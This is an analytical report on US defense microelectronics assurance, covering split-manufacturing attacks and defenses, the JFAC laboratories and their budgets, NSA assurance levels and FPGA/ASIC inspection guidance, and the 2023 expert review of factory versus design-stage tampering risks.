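The main objection came while the first chips were being made. In *Is split manufacturing secure?*, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013) wrote a program that carried out the attack from the adder example. For each open connection, it listed the permitted sources, ruled out any that would create a loop, and chose the nearest. It correctly restored 96 percent of the missing connections.

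However, their circuits were tiny, ranging from six gates to 3,513. They also kept the design's division into blocks, so the attacker knew which connections to look for. Designers now often merge the blocks before layout. The table shows how well guessing worked on other circuits, using figures from Perez and Pagliarini.

| Gates in the circuit | Method of attack | Connections guessed correctly |
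|---|---|---|
| 3,513 | Nearest connection, blocks kept (2013) | 94% |
| 3,513 | Nearest connection, blocks merged (2018) | 42% |
| 3,513 | Adds timing, wire direction and electrical load (2018) | 93% |
| 94,249 | Nearest connection, blocks merged (2018) | under 1% |
| 94,249 | Adds timing, wire direction and electrical load (2018) | 17% |
| 847,000 | Gate positions only (2016) | 5.5% |
| 847,000 | Machine learning (2018) | 2.6% |

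The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers cut the circuits at different layers. Still, larger designs are clearly better protected, and the chips that the government worries about are usually large. Even if 96 percent of the connections were correct, 40 in every 1,000 would be wrong, which is enough to ruin a copy of the chip.

A low score doesn't make a chip safe. On the 847,000-gate circuit, the machine-learning attack usually failed to pick the right connection, but in up to 83 percent of cases it included the right one on a short list. An attacker who recovers one block can also look for repeats of it elsewhere. Researchers don't agree on how useful a partly recovered circuit is. The machine-learning method needs complete layouts to learn from, which Perez and Pagliarini consider a weakness, but a commercial foundry has plenty of them from its other customers.

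The attacks have also improved. The neural network in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2019) was 1.21 times as accurate as the 2018 timing-and-direction method on circuits cut at the first metal layer, and it took less than 1 percent of the time. This result bears on the claim by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that a cut at that layer is secure, although the test again used small circuits.

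Another kind of attack, which doesn't rely on distance, treats every possible connection as a switch and uses a logic solver to find settings that make the circuit behave like a working chip. In two studies from 2019, it recovered a logically correct circuit every time, including the one with 94,249 gates. The attacker needs a finished chip to compare against, and Perez and Pagliarini point out that military chips aren't sold openly. An adversary might still get one from a captured weapon in time to alter the chips in the next order.

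### The replies

Rajendran and colleagues also proposed the first defense, which is to swap some of the connection points so that the nearest one is wrong. On their largest circuit, 49 swaps only reduced the attacker's correct guesses from 94 to 91 percent. But they chose the swaps to cause the most errors, and the attacker's version of the circuit would get about half of its output bits wrong.

Later defenses removed more of the clues. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) measured how much the distance between two gates reveals about whether they are connected, then rearranged the gates so that distance revealed less. Scattering them at random worked best but slowed the circuit and increased its power use and area too much. Grouping gates of the same type, or gates that weren't connected to each other, kept correct guesses about connections to between 2 and 6 percent on two small circuits,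 compared with 13 and 17 percent without the defense.

*Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) went further by giving the untrusted factory a deliberately wrong circuit, which the upper wiring corrects. Design software lays out the wrong circuit as if it were real, so the clues all point to false connections. Perez and Pagliarini report that correct guesses fell from more than 90 percent to zero, with an overall overhead below 10 percent.

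All these defenses were tested against known attacks, and a better attack could defeat them. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) offered a mathematical proof of security instead. Its method locks the lower layers with a secret key, which the upper wiring supplies. In a typical lock of this kind, an added gate inverts a signal or passes it unchanged, depending on one bit of the key. A 64-bit key allows 2⁶⁴ possible circuits, about 18 quintillion, and the distance between gates shouldn't help the attacker choose among them.

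Another approach, described in *Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation* (2020), divides a system between two complete chips instead of splitting one chip's layers between factories. A trusted factory makes one chip with an older process, and an untrusted factory makes the other with an advanced process. Neither factory has to build on the other's unfinished wafers, but the designer must find a good place to divide the system.

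### Why factories were reluctant

Two companies have to cooperate closely to make a split chip, and few had reason to. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper by an industry and government working group under the National Defense Industrial Association, saw "no visible near-term likelihood" of splitting with an untrusted factory. Each new pairing of factories is in effect a new manufacturing process that someone has to develop and qualify. The factories would have to share closely guarded process details. Customers would also want a full set of proven circuit blocks, and the group cited an estimate that the industry spent about $500 million a year developing such blocks for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company alone.

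This verdict is more credible because people close to TIC helped reach it. Todd Bauer of Sandia, the laboratory that coordinated the program's chips, chaired the subcommittee on splitting. Another contributor, Dan Radack of the Institute for Defense Analyses, had presented TIC's progress at a 2013 conference. A speaker's abstract in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) likewise stated there were no current alternatives to the Trusted Foundry.

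Split manufacturing assumes that the two factories don't collude, as *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* notes. TIC's own two factories came under one owner in 2015, when GlobalFoundries, which had made the program's front ends, took over IBM's chip plants, including the one that had added the wiring. GlobalFoundries ran the former IBM operation through an American subsidiary, but the separation now depended on the company's internal rules.

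### Finding a change or preventing a useful one

TRUST's planners assumed that a hostile state could get the design. TIC relied on the opposite assumption, because splitting only works if the adversary doesn't have the design. A spy who copies the netlist from the design company can give it to the factory, which then has little left to guess. Perez and Pagliarini write that splitting "virtually stops making sense" in this case, and they concentrate on attackers without the netlist, which is an optimistic assumption for the kind of adversary that TRUST's planners expected.

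Some sabotage also doesn't require knowing the circuit, such as thinning the insulation so that chips wear out early. Polla hoped that any added circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered," since the trusted factory controls the upper wiring. But an extra gate in a row of ordinary ones could draw power from the same supply lines as its neighbors.

IARPA therefore kept verification as one of TIC's four research areas. Splitting manufacture can make verification easier. Polla suggested having the untrusted factory produce regular, repeating patterns of transistors, which inspectors could check thoroughly before the trusted factory turned them into a particular circuit. He conceded that the most uniform patterns would significantly reduce the quality of the design.

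Inspection requires nothing from the factory and works on chips the government already owns, whereas splitting only helps with new custom designs. NDIA estimated that delayering a sample and comparing it with its layout would cost $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the chip, and considered this affordable for sensitive programs. It suggested checking a sample from each batch of wafers.

Splitting manufacture can also keep a design secret from the factory, which inspection can't do. This protection ends once the chip is finished, because the chip then contains all its wiring and anyone who obtains a copy can delayer it.

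## The defense laboratories that carry on the work

DARPA and IARPA fund research for only a few years, so other organizations have to maintain the tools and use them on chips for real weapons. In the Defense Department, the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a federation of existing laboratories and offices, does that job. Its members serve program offices, the teams that develop and buy a particular weapon or other system. According to GOMACTech's *JFAC Workshop*, the laboratories look for vulnerabilities, assess proposed fixes, provide testing tools and pass on information about new threats.

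### JFAC's place in law

JFAC's legal basis is 10 U.S.C. 4128. An unrelated program on the management of defense laboratories has the same section number. *Title 10* puts JFAC in the office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. JFAC is meant to ensure that the department's hardware and software are "free from intentional and unintentional vulnerability" throughout development and deployment. A steering group governs JFAC. Each member organization has at least one seat, and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition co-chair the group.

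JFAC has administrative duties, such as helping the department pool its purchases of assurance tools, and must also develop common test methods and independent means of verification. Other duties promote quantifiable assurance, which means checking a chip's integrity from data recorded during commercial design and manufacture. The law directs JFAC to use data from companies' own assurance processes and to write guidance on the evidence contractors should supply when they design an ASIC.

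That guidance must also cover a library of certified circuit blocks for designers to reuse. Such a library could make purchased blocks, which were a difficulty for TRUST, easier to check, because a laboratory could examine a block once and designers could use it many times. However, a Trojan that the laboratory missed would be in every design that used the block.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.50* (2025) makes the under secretary for research, working with the acquisition office, responsible for access to trusted chips and for methods of checking them.

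### Crane, the Air Force and the NSA

*DoD Microelectronics* (NSA, 2023) lists four laboratories that do JFAC's hardware work: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Air Force Research Laboratory, an Army laboratory for aviation and missiles, and the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana.

Crane, which received the optical microscope from IRIS, also has a management role. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017), part of the fiscal 2018 budget request, made it responsible for running the department's long-term strategy for trusted chips day to day. Crane had 3,794 civilian employees and 1,277 contractors in fiscal 2024, according to NSWC Crane (2025). These totals include people who work on electromagnetic warfare, hypersonic weapons and much else, so they don't show how many inspect chips.

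The Air Force laboratory had experience from both DARPA programs. It had the TRUST tools by 2015, and its researchers worked with Crane on the laser repair that DARPA described in 2014.

NSA drafts JFAC's public guidance on chips and established its three levels of assurance, according to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. NSA's laboratory helps program offices find, analyze and fix vulnerabilities. Slides from the National Cryptologic Foundation describe NSA as JFAC's technical lead on FPGAs.

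### Three kinds of analysis

The 2017 budget request divides the laboratories' work into three kinds. One is physical verification, the destructive analysis of chips and circuit boards. As in TRUST's factory task, this includes delayering a chip and comparing it with its layout file, which can reveal a change made in the factory.

Functional analysis screens selected critical parts without destroying them, for example by watching which transistors switch while a chip runs. It can miss a Trojan whose trigger doesn't occur during the test.

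Design verification examines files rather than finished hardware. These files include designs, purchased circuit blocks, netlists, bitstreams and firmware (the basic software built into a device). It can find a Trojan added before manufacture, but it can't show whether the factory made the chip as designed.

Each kind covers some of what the others miss, so a laboratory that can do only one or two has to send part of the job elsewhere.

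### The money requested for 2018

The Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $83.6 million for a new budget line, Trusted and Assured Microelectronics. Almost half, $41.5 million, was for verification capability and standards, and the rest was for research into new ways of making chips trustworthy. The plan for the following years was similar, as the table shows (in millions of dollars).

| Fiscal year | Verification and standards | New approaches | Total |
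|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (request) | 41.5 | 42.1 | 83.6 |
| 2019 (plan) | 41.6 | 40.1 | 81.7 |
| 2020 (plan) | 39.9 | 39.7 | 79.7 |
| 2021 (plan) | 39.1 | 29.8 | 68.9 |
| 2022 (plan) | 39.9 | 31.0 | 70.9 |

Verification and standards would receive about $202 million over the five years. The TRUST contracts listed by Defense Industry Daily totaled $46.3 million, slightly more than an average year of this funding.

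The Trusted Foundry's budget line had already been paying for the work. When the department moved the money out of that line, about 30 percent of its major weapons programs relied on the Trusted Foundry. The department reasoned that program offices would need verification when they couldn't use the foundry.

The $41.5 million also had to cover more than inspection. Besides laboratory equipment, imaging software and more specialists, it was for industry standards, agreements with FPGA vendors, access to companies' proprietary designs, and training. The request doesn't divide the sum among these uses. The research half, however, included some money for inspection, since imaging and forensics was one of its six technical areas. The other five included electronic markers for components, an idea similar to DARPA's SHIELD, and the production of advanced chips in small quantities.

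### The gaps it admitted

The request named four weaknesses in the laboratories' abilities:

- analyzing chips at nodes below 45 nanometers
- completing analyses quickly enough
- checking circuit blocks from outside firms
- analyzing chips other than ASICs, especially FPGAs

The first gap covered every recent generation of chips. Even GlobalFoundries, which stopped at 12 nanometers in 2018, was far past the point where JFAC had difficulty. That point matches the best result DARPA reported for IRIS in 2012, at 45 nanometers.

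The other three had been on DARPA's list since TRUST, which set targets for speed and covered both FPGAs and purchased blocks. Ten years later, either the research had not solved these problems or the laboratories didn't yet have the solutions in a form they could use routinely.

The department's main goal was to have at least two laboratories that could do all three kinds of analysis, which suggests that no more than one could in 2017. But the goal applied to "state-of-the-practice parts," meaning parts in common use, so the department could meet it without closing the gap on the most advanced chips.

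The other measures of success were a higher probability of detecting Trojans and counterfeits, and a lower cost and shorter time per chip. The request gives no starting values or targets for any of them. TRUST did have numerical targets, so an outsider could at least tell what would have counted as success.

### Access to factories took most of the growth

The Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program had $593 million in fiscal 2021 funding, more than eight times the amount in the 2017 plan, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The program's funding rose to $793 million in 2022 and over $1 billion in 2024.

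CSIS describes three main projects, none of which is an inspection project. About half of the money went to one that gives the military access to advanced American factories and develops security measures with the manufacturers. A second pays for chips with special military uses, such as those that withstand radiation, and the third pays for advanced packaging.

If the department kept to its plan of spending about $40 million a year on verification and standards, their share of the program fell from half in 2018 to about 7 percent in 2021 and 5 percent in 2022. CSIS gives no separate figure for inspection, so the laboratories may have received more than planned, but their budget would have had to grow about sevenfold by 2021 to remain half of the program.

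HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* lists a fiscal 2026 request of $512.2 million for the program's original budget line. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 total, because the program also had a second line, for which HigherGov lists a 2024 request of $297.6 million. CSIS did report a decline in the program's base funding for 2025, before any additions by Congress.

Other budget lines also pay for factories. The Air Force requested $105.0 million for 2026 for secure advanced manufacturing and packaging, according to HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave*. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, the agency that accredits trusted suppliers, runs the Trusted Foundry under a separate line, which HigherGov's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support* describes.

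### Three levels of assurance

JFAC can't examine every chip the military buys, so it has to decide which ones are worth the expense. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. The level depends on how much harm would follow if the system failed or an adversary took control of it, and determines which attacks the program office must guard against.

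| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the system fails | Meaningful loss of capability, but essential operations continue | Grave, but backups are available | Extremely grave, possibly threatening the government's existence |
| Access the attacker needs | One easy point, such as an American without a security clearance | One difficult point, such as an American with a clearance, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
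| Attacker's technology | Public tools and research | Methods that researchers have shown to be practical | Methods that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
| Attacker's effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national program |
| Result for the attacker | Can disable or control the system on command | Creates a weakness for later use, or affects only some systems | Reduces performance, or has effects that are hard to aim |

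Each level also includes the attacks in the columns to its left. In the last row, the most important systems need protection against the least useful attacks. An adversary will try cheap, effective attacks first, so every system needs protection against those. Guarding against an expensive attack that may not work as intended is worthwhile only for the most important systems.

TRUST's planners always assumed an adversary with a nation's resources and counted any change to the chip as a problem. NSA instead ranks attacks by likelihood, which it estimates from their cost and their value to the attacker. This saves money on less critical systems, but the estimates could be wrong. An adversary who knows the levels can also look for an attack that takes seven person-years and aim it at a Level 1 system.

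NSA uses an airplane to show how a program office chooses levels. The official in charge decides that the airplane as a whole needs Level 3, and every critical component starts at that level. Analysts then consider what would happen if each one failed. A component stays at Level 3 if its failure would end or seriously weaken the mission. It drops to Level 2 if the resulting loss would be partial and acceptable, and to Level 1 if the loss would be negligible.

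The analysts also have to consider how a component could affect others in the system. A chip that distributes power may be simple, but an adversary who controls it could shut down everything it supplies. NSA therefore says that no networked component should have a lower level than another that trusts it or shares an unfiltered connection with it. In an airplane with many connected computers, this rule could keep a large number of chips at Level 3.

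Program offices must then record their choices in a protection plan and apply the guide's safeguards for that level. NSA expects ordinary commercial technology to be enough for Level 1, while Level 3 will probably require direct work with a JFAC laboratory. NSA wants every program office to have JFAC review its risk plan before the critical design review, the last major design check before building begins.

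### When an FPGA has to come apart

The NSA released its first four reports on FPGAs in December 2022 (NSA, 2022). The 2023 guide for Level 3 covers ten threats, and most of its safeguards are controls on people, files and software. For example, program offices should use staff with security clearances, record every change to a design, and have someone other than the designer review it.

NSA calls for delayering mainly as a defense against malicious counterfeits, a term it uses broadly to include chips that an adversary has altered inside the authorized factory. At Level 1, a cryptographic identity is enough protection against counterfeits. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can read out, and the buyer uses information from the vendor to confirm that the chip has the key. But a chip altered in the authorized factory would pass this test, so NSA requires physical inspection at Levels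 2 and 3.

NSA relies on inspection because program offices have no control over the factories that make FPGAs, most of which are foreign-owned. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, wanted control over factories because it didn't trust inspection. NSA wrote that JFAC could identify feasible attacks against every manufacturing safeguard it had considered.

The inspector follows an industry standard, AS6171, which starts with the least destructive tests. The inspector first looks at the package and X-rays it, and finally delayers a chip, images it and compares every layer with a reference. At Level 3, the program office has to do this for only one chip, which again assumes that the others are the same.

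The reference can be the vendor's layout file or images, or another chip that came directly from the vendor. If someone altered the masks, the reference chip may contain the same change, and the comparison would show no difference. The layout file is a safer reference, although vendors may be reluctant to share it.

If a chip is too advanced for a laboratory to delayer completely, NSA also allows the inspector to work from the back and compare only the transistors, their contacts and the first layer of metal. This would catch added transistors but not a change confined to the upper wiring. If even that isn't possible, the program office should ask JFAC for advice. The guide doesn't specify at which node this happens, but it shows that the first of the gaps from 2017 was still open in 2023, at least for some chips.

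Level 3 assumes that some people with clearances are working for the adversary, and the inspectors could be among them. A dishonest laboratory might throw the samples away and send back pictures of a good chip. NSA recommends that program offices require the laboratory to return the samples and choose at least one further check, such as hiding known bad parts among the samples or hiring a second laboratory. Like TRUST's test articles, the hidden bad parts test the inspectors' skill, but they also test their honesty.

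### Changes that are already in the design

Comparison with a reference can't reveal a Trojan in the FPGA's original design, the kind of case IRIS was meant to handle. NSA considers finding a designed-in Trojan nearly impossible and wrote that "no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee" its absence. That view is hard to reconcile with the purpose Congress gave JFAC and with DARPA's hope in 2011 of determining "unambiguously" whether a chip contained malicious changes.

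Under the guide, JFAC shares the work by examining commonly used FPGA families in advance and giving program offices the findings, some of which are classified. It asks the offices which FPGAs they use and how, so it can start with the families whose failure would affect the most systems. A Trojan in a family's design would be in every chip of that family, so one thorough examination could serve many weapons.

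NSA recommends equivalence checking for the bitstream, a method that some TRUST performers used. It tests whether the final configuration does exactly what the designer's code specifies, which would reveal a Trojan that the vendor's software had added. But the bitstream's secret format still makes the check difficult, and NSA refers program offices to JFAC for information on commercial tools that can help.

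### The 2026 reports on custom chips

On August 25, 2026, NSA published its first two reports devoted to ASICs. One catalogs threats in 18 categories, including compromised design requirements, computer systems, design software and purchased circuit blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other gives safeguards for Level 1. It is the first of three planned reports, one for each level, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026).

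ASICs may have come later because the trusted-supplier rule (quoted in NDIA slides) already covered them but not standard FPGAs. Yet ASICs are better suited to inspection, since the customer normally has the layout file.

Rambus, which sells chip designs and security technology, says the new guidance keeps the trusted-supplier rule. A program office must use accredited suppliers unless it seeks a waiver. If any part of the design or manufacture takes place elsewhere, the office should do additional checks on that part. It also has to study the threats to its own chip and choose among several safeguards for each threat, instead of following one fixed list.

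Rambus reports that the guidance mainly covers a single chip in its own package, although some of the advice may also apply to packages that combine or stack several chips. It excludes software that runs on the chip. The limited coverage of multi-chip packages will matter more over time, because military systems increasingly combine chips from different suppliers in one package. An inspector would have to check each chip and the connections between them.

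In 2022, NSA listed nine guides that it had published or expected to publish, one at each of three levels for FPGAs, custom chips and off-the-shelf parts. When the August 2026 reports came out, its public list included all three guides for FPGAs, one for custom chips and none for off-the-shelf parts, the chips for which DARPA had started IRIS 16 years earlier.

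## The 2023 review: was the factory the right place to look?

In August 2023, a panel of 27 experts led by Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, reached a consensus that, for the most advanced chips, manufacture is one of the stages where tampering is least likely (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). TIC, the Trusted Foundry and one of TRUST's three tasks had all treated the factory as a main source of danger. The panel wanted the Pentagon to spend its next money on other stages.

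The congressional committee that ordered the review in July 2022 already favored quantifiable assurance, which relies on companies' own data. The Pentagon had said it could not plan a move to this method until it proved the method protected chips at least as well as the Trusted Foundry. The committee worried that no method could pass such a test, because any security model is so hard to prove. It also pointed out that commercial companies make millions of chips a day with very high yields. But high yields don't rule out dormant Trojans, because a chip that contains one can still work as it should.

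The panel's members came from government, defense contractors, the chip industry and universities. They included the NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering, a specialist from Crane, and Kerry Bernstein, who had been DARPA's program manager for IRIS. Ten of the 27 had also worked on an earlier Defense Science Board study, *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022), as leaders, members, staff or advisers, so the two studies were not fully independent. The earlier study's findings are classified, as were three of the briefings the panel heard, so outsiders can read the panel's conclusions but not all the evidence for them.

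### Trusting people and trusting data

The panel described the Trusted Foundry as a layer of security rules on top of GlobalFoundries' ordinary commercial production. People with clearances handle or oversee the sensitive work, which keeps classified information from leaking. The panel found that the program also relies on normal factory practice to keep the chips free of alterations, without checking that it does. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to assume cleared staff have not sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it.

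Supporters of the trusted program claimed more for it in slides from an NDIA conference two months later, which said that it "prevents intentional or unintentional modification or tampering." Clearances and controlled access probably make sabotage harder, but nobody can know that they have prevented it without checking the finished product.

Quantifiable assurance relies on records instead. Chip factories constantly measure their work to find unwanted variation, and an independent analyst could search the same measurements for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay between two steps might mean someone had time to alter a batch of wafers. Different treatment of one customer's batch would also be suspicious, and production records could reveal that the factory had made extra copies of a chip. The method also covers design. For example, a circuit can be arranged to leave little room for a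 Trojan or to make an added one easier to detect.

The panel wanted both methods because they protect different things. Process data can help show that a chip is unaltered, but it can't satisfy the rules that restrict who may see classified and export-controlled designs. The usefulness of each method also depends on the factory's age. Older plants with little automation produce few useful records. The newest plants are so automated that extra controls on people would cost a lot and add little.

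The Trusted Foundry's most advanced accredited process was also only 12 nanometers, accredited in March 2023, and the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. The panel therefore proposed adding optional layers of security to ordinary commercial production. A program could use data checks alone or combine them with controls for export-restricted or classified work. Cost estimates for a classified layer ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel considered none of them credible without further analysis.

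### A GPS chip and three prototypes

Quantifiable assurance grew out of a problem with a military GPS receiver. The receiver needed a more advanced chip than any accredited factory could make, and the Pentagon refused to waive its rule on trusted suppliers. The program office responded with its own analysis of the threats and possible safeguards, which the Pentagon eventually approved as a pilot. The designers also left military features out of the manufactured chip so that those features could be loaded later. The State Department then ruled that the arms export rules did not cover the manufactured chip. Gaining access to the technology took more than two years.

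The GPS program also showed how hard it can be to obtain a complete reference design. It required contractors to give JFAC all their design information, but licenses and confidentiality agreements kept some purchased circuit blocks out of the files. This limited JFAC's ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently.

Microsoft led the main test of quantifiable assurance, a project called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP). Design work began in November 2021 on a space microprocessor and a mixed-signal chip from BAE Systems, and a digital transceiver from Raytheon. Intel made two of the chips and GlobalFoundries made the third. The factories received the designs in December 2022 and finished the wafers in May 2023.

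Both design teams and both factories delivered the data the government asked for. The companies already recorded all of it except the country of origin, but they had to compile and format it by hand. Access was a bigger difficulty, because licenses restricted some files to named individuals and some suppliers of design software required confidentiality agreements before anyone could see their programs' output. The volume of data was also daunting. Reviewers mostly examined each type of record separately, although the panel expected comparisons between types to be more revealing.

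The pilot found inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. But it mainly tested whether companies could supply the records and whether reviewers could use them. Coleman gives no detection rate for planted changes, the measure that TRUST used. The panel also reported before the assessment of the manufacturing data was finished. The pilot excluded packaging and covered only Level 1, the least demanding of NSA's three levels.

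Microsoft, Intel and Raytheon each had an employee on the panel. That is a reason to test the method independently, with planted changes, before relying on it, though it doesn't discredit the findings, many of which criticize the project.

### Where the panel saw the danger

The panel rated each stage in a custom chip's life for the risk that someone would alter the chip and the risk that someone would learn its secrets. The table shows the ratings for making a chip and preparing it for use.

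| Stage | Likelihood of tampering | Risk from tampering | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Depends on the program |
| Checking the design | Medium | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
| Making the masks | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing the finished silicon | High | High | Medium-high |
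| Configuration and programming | High | High | Depends on the program |

"Depends on the program" means the Pentagon's own decisions largely determine the likelihood. The panel rated the consequences of tampering as high at every stage, so the differences in risk come entirely from its estimates of likelihood. It gave no numbers for these estimates and explained little about the individual ratings.

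The review justified the low ratings by arguing that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip or a manufacturing process without being detected. The most advanced factories guard their customers' designs closely and check their own work in detail. Almost everything else would be an easier target.

The panel also considered how much control the Pentagon has at each stage. The Pentagon has a lot of influence over design and configuration, which its own contractors usually handle, and very little over what happens inside a commercial factory. It could therefore do the most at the stages where the risks were greatest. The panel complained that past efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers and done little for the weaker stages.

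The review panel concluded that increased security for mask and wafer manufacture "should NOT be the priority," and that money should go first to design, packaging, testing and configuration. On another slide, it recommended investing less in manufacture. Breaking Defense's *For DoD microelectronics, invest more in data-centric approach* reported this as advice to spend less on the Trusted Foundry. But the panel also wanted to keep the Trusted Foundry for classified designs, so its advice was mainly about where to spend additional money.

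The ranking applies to a small share of military chips. The panel studied custom digital chips below 12 nanometers, but most chips in military systems are off-the-shelf parts. The panel recommended extending the analysis to those parts, to analog chips and to older technologies. A finding about highly automated modern factories may not hold for the older plants that still supply many weapons. The pilot's three chips were also just outside the panel's range, since they came from 16- and 12-nanometer processes.

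### How this compares with TRUST's reasoning

The panel did not discuss TRUST, and its complaint about past efforts only partly applies to that program. DARPA had considered design perhaps the hardest of TRUST's tasks, and the Defense Science Board had thought that design and mask data were a more likely target than the factory. The panel's high rating for design is therefore consistent with what the program's planners already believed.

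TRUST's planners and the panel disagree mainly about whether to set priorities by likelihood. The planners assumed that a hostile state could get in, and treated a factory's clean record as no evidence about its next order. On that view, a low estimate of likelihood is a poor reason to leave a stage unchecked, especially when the consequences are severe. The panel answers that money is limited and adversaries prefer easy targets. That is a sound reason to fix the easy targets first, but it weakens as the Pentagon fixes them, because the factory then becomes relatively more attractive.

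The two approaches also differ in who collects the evidence. Wilt and his colleagues wanted TRUST's inspectors to use only data measured by trusted people. Quantifiable assurance uses the factory's own data and, as the panel acknowledged, depends on the factory's willingness to share it. Those records could expose a dishonest employee who can't alter all of them. They are much less useful if the factory's managers, or a government with power over them, are involved and can supply false ones. The panel recommended that independent assessors work alongside the supplier. That would help, but a laboratory that takes apart a finished chip doesn't have to rely on the factory's data.

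Inspecting a finished chip can also reveal some changes made outside the factory, if the inspector has a reliable reference design from before the change. For example, if layout software adds gates after engineers have checked the netlist, comparing the chip with that netlist should reveal them. Delayering can reveal that someone substituted a different chip during packaging, if the sample includes one of the substitutes. However, a dishonest tester could copy a secret key or approve a faulty chip without changing any wiring. Malicious firmware or a malicious bitstream doesn't change the wiring either, so the inspector has to check the firmware or bitstream file.

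Delayering is best at detecting changes to masks and wafers, the two stages the panel considered least risky. If the panel is right, a laboratory that only delayers chips would miss most of the danger, and JFAC's work on design files and configurations deserves a larger share of the funding. Delayering would still help check the panel's assumption, because without it the main evidence that factories are safe would come from the factories themselves.

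The panel also saw a role for inspection. It said the highest level of protection against tampering might include, for example, independent verification of the design before manufacture and physical examination by JFAC afterward. It recommended more testing of "dark" circuitry, the parts of a chip that ordinary tests don't exercise, using heat measurements or picosecond imaging circuit analysis, which records the faint light that transistors emit when they switch.

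### Whether anyone can measure assurance

The panel found that nobody can measure or quantify assurance, so the name "quantifiable assurance" was wrong and confusing. It defined assurance as confidence that a part will do its job when needed, do nothing else, and not expose protected information. In its view, people can judge this from evidence and analysis. But the panel's own glossary still described the method as a way of "evaluating and quantifying" risks. NSA had also called its levels of assurance a "consistent and measurable approach" in 2022.

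TRUST's probability of detection was a number, but it measured the inspector's performance on planted changes. Confidence in a particular part also depends on how likely it was that someone had altered the part in the first place. If p is that likelihood and d is the probability that an inspection detects an altered chip, then the chance that a chip is altered even though it passed is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

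This assumes that the inspector eventually clears every unaltered chip. Suppose d is 90 percent. If one chip in 10 is altered before inspection, about one in 91 of those that pass will still be altered. If one in 1,000 is altered beforehand, about one in 10,000 of those that pass will be. The inspection is equally good in both cases, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of about 110. Nobody has a reliable value of p for sabotage by a foreign state.

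The value of d is also uncertain, because a test team's Trojans may be easier to find than those an adversary designs to evade the inspectors' methods.

The panel was therefore right that no test score can measure total confidence. But the calculation also shows that a good inspection reduces the odds of an altered chip about tenfold, whatever the starting odds. A buyer could use that figure to compare two inspection methods or decide whether a second inspection is worth its price. Quantifiable assurance had no comparable figure in 2023.

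The panel recommended assurance cases, a method from safety engineering, instead of a score. The people responsible for a chip make a claim about it, for example that it contains no unauthorized circuits, and set out their argument, evidence and assumptions for others to examine. For deciding when a chip has enough safeguards, the panel borrowed the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable." An organization keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would far outweigh the risk it removes. Applying the rule still requires at least a rough estimate of how much risk each safeguard removes, and for inspection, that estimate would have to come from tests like TRUST's.

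### Too few people and tools

The panel found that JFAC had neither the resources nor the structure to help program offices judge the risk of individual components. Many people in the Pentagon didn't know about JFAC's hardware laboratories or what they could do. The panel wrote that the wider national security community lacked the tools, standards, techniques and workforce to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips. Six years earlier, the Pentagon had admitted that its laboratories had difficulty with chips below 45 nanometers.

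The panel published these staffing figures, in full-time posts:

| Work | Government | Contractor support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot programs | 0.75 | 3.2 | 3.75 |
| Microelectronics assurance | 81 | 134 | 215 |
| Policy, standards and guidance | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The 215 posts covered all the microelectronics assurance work that the under secretary for research funded through the Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program. Not all of them were at JFAC, and the table doesn't show how many involved inspecting chips. Contractors filled 62 percent of the posts.

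The table supports the panel's complaint about quantifiable assurance better than its complaint about JFAC. The pilot programs, which included RAMP and a packaging project, had only about four posts between them. (The two figures in that row add up to 3.95, not 3.75.) Even so, the information the Pentagon gave the panel was not enough to work out the total resources devoted to quantifiable assurance. The panel published no workload, backlog or target staffing level for JFAC that would show how large the shortage was. Some panel members came from JFAC's laboratories, so they knew the problem well but had an interest in a larger budget.

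### What changed after 2023

Reed told a defense conference in October 2023 that the review had informed a new Pentagon policy on access to trusted chips, due in April 2024 (*Program Protection and Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering Initiatives*, 2023). Congress had originally set a deadline of September 2019. The Pentagon issued the policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (DoD, 2025), on June 27, 2025.

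It replaced the disputed name with "evidence-based assurance," which it defines as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise, military organizations can use evidence-based assurance or another risk-based method that their head has approved. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, the handling of purchased circuit blocks and the use of an accredited supplier. This largely follows the panel's advice to combine the two approaches.

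The panel had proposed creating a standards board led by the NSA and an executive agent to connect weapons programs with suitable commercial chips. The 2025 policy instead divides the work among existing offices.

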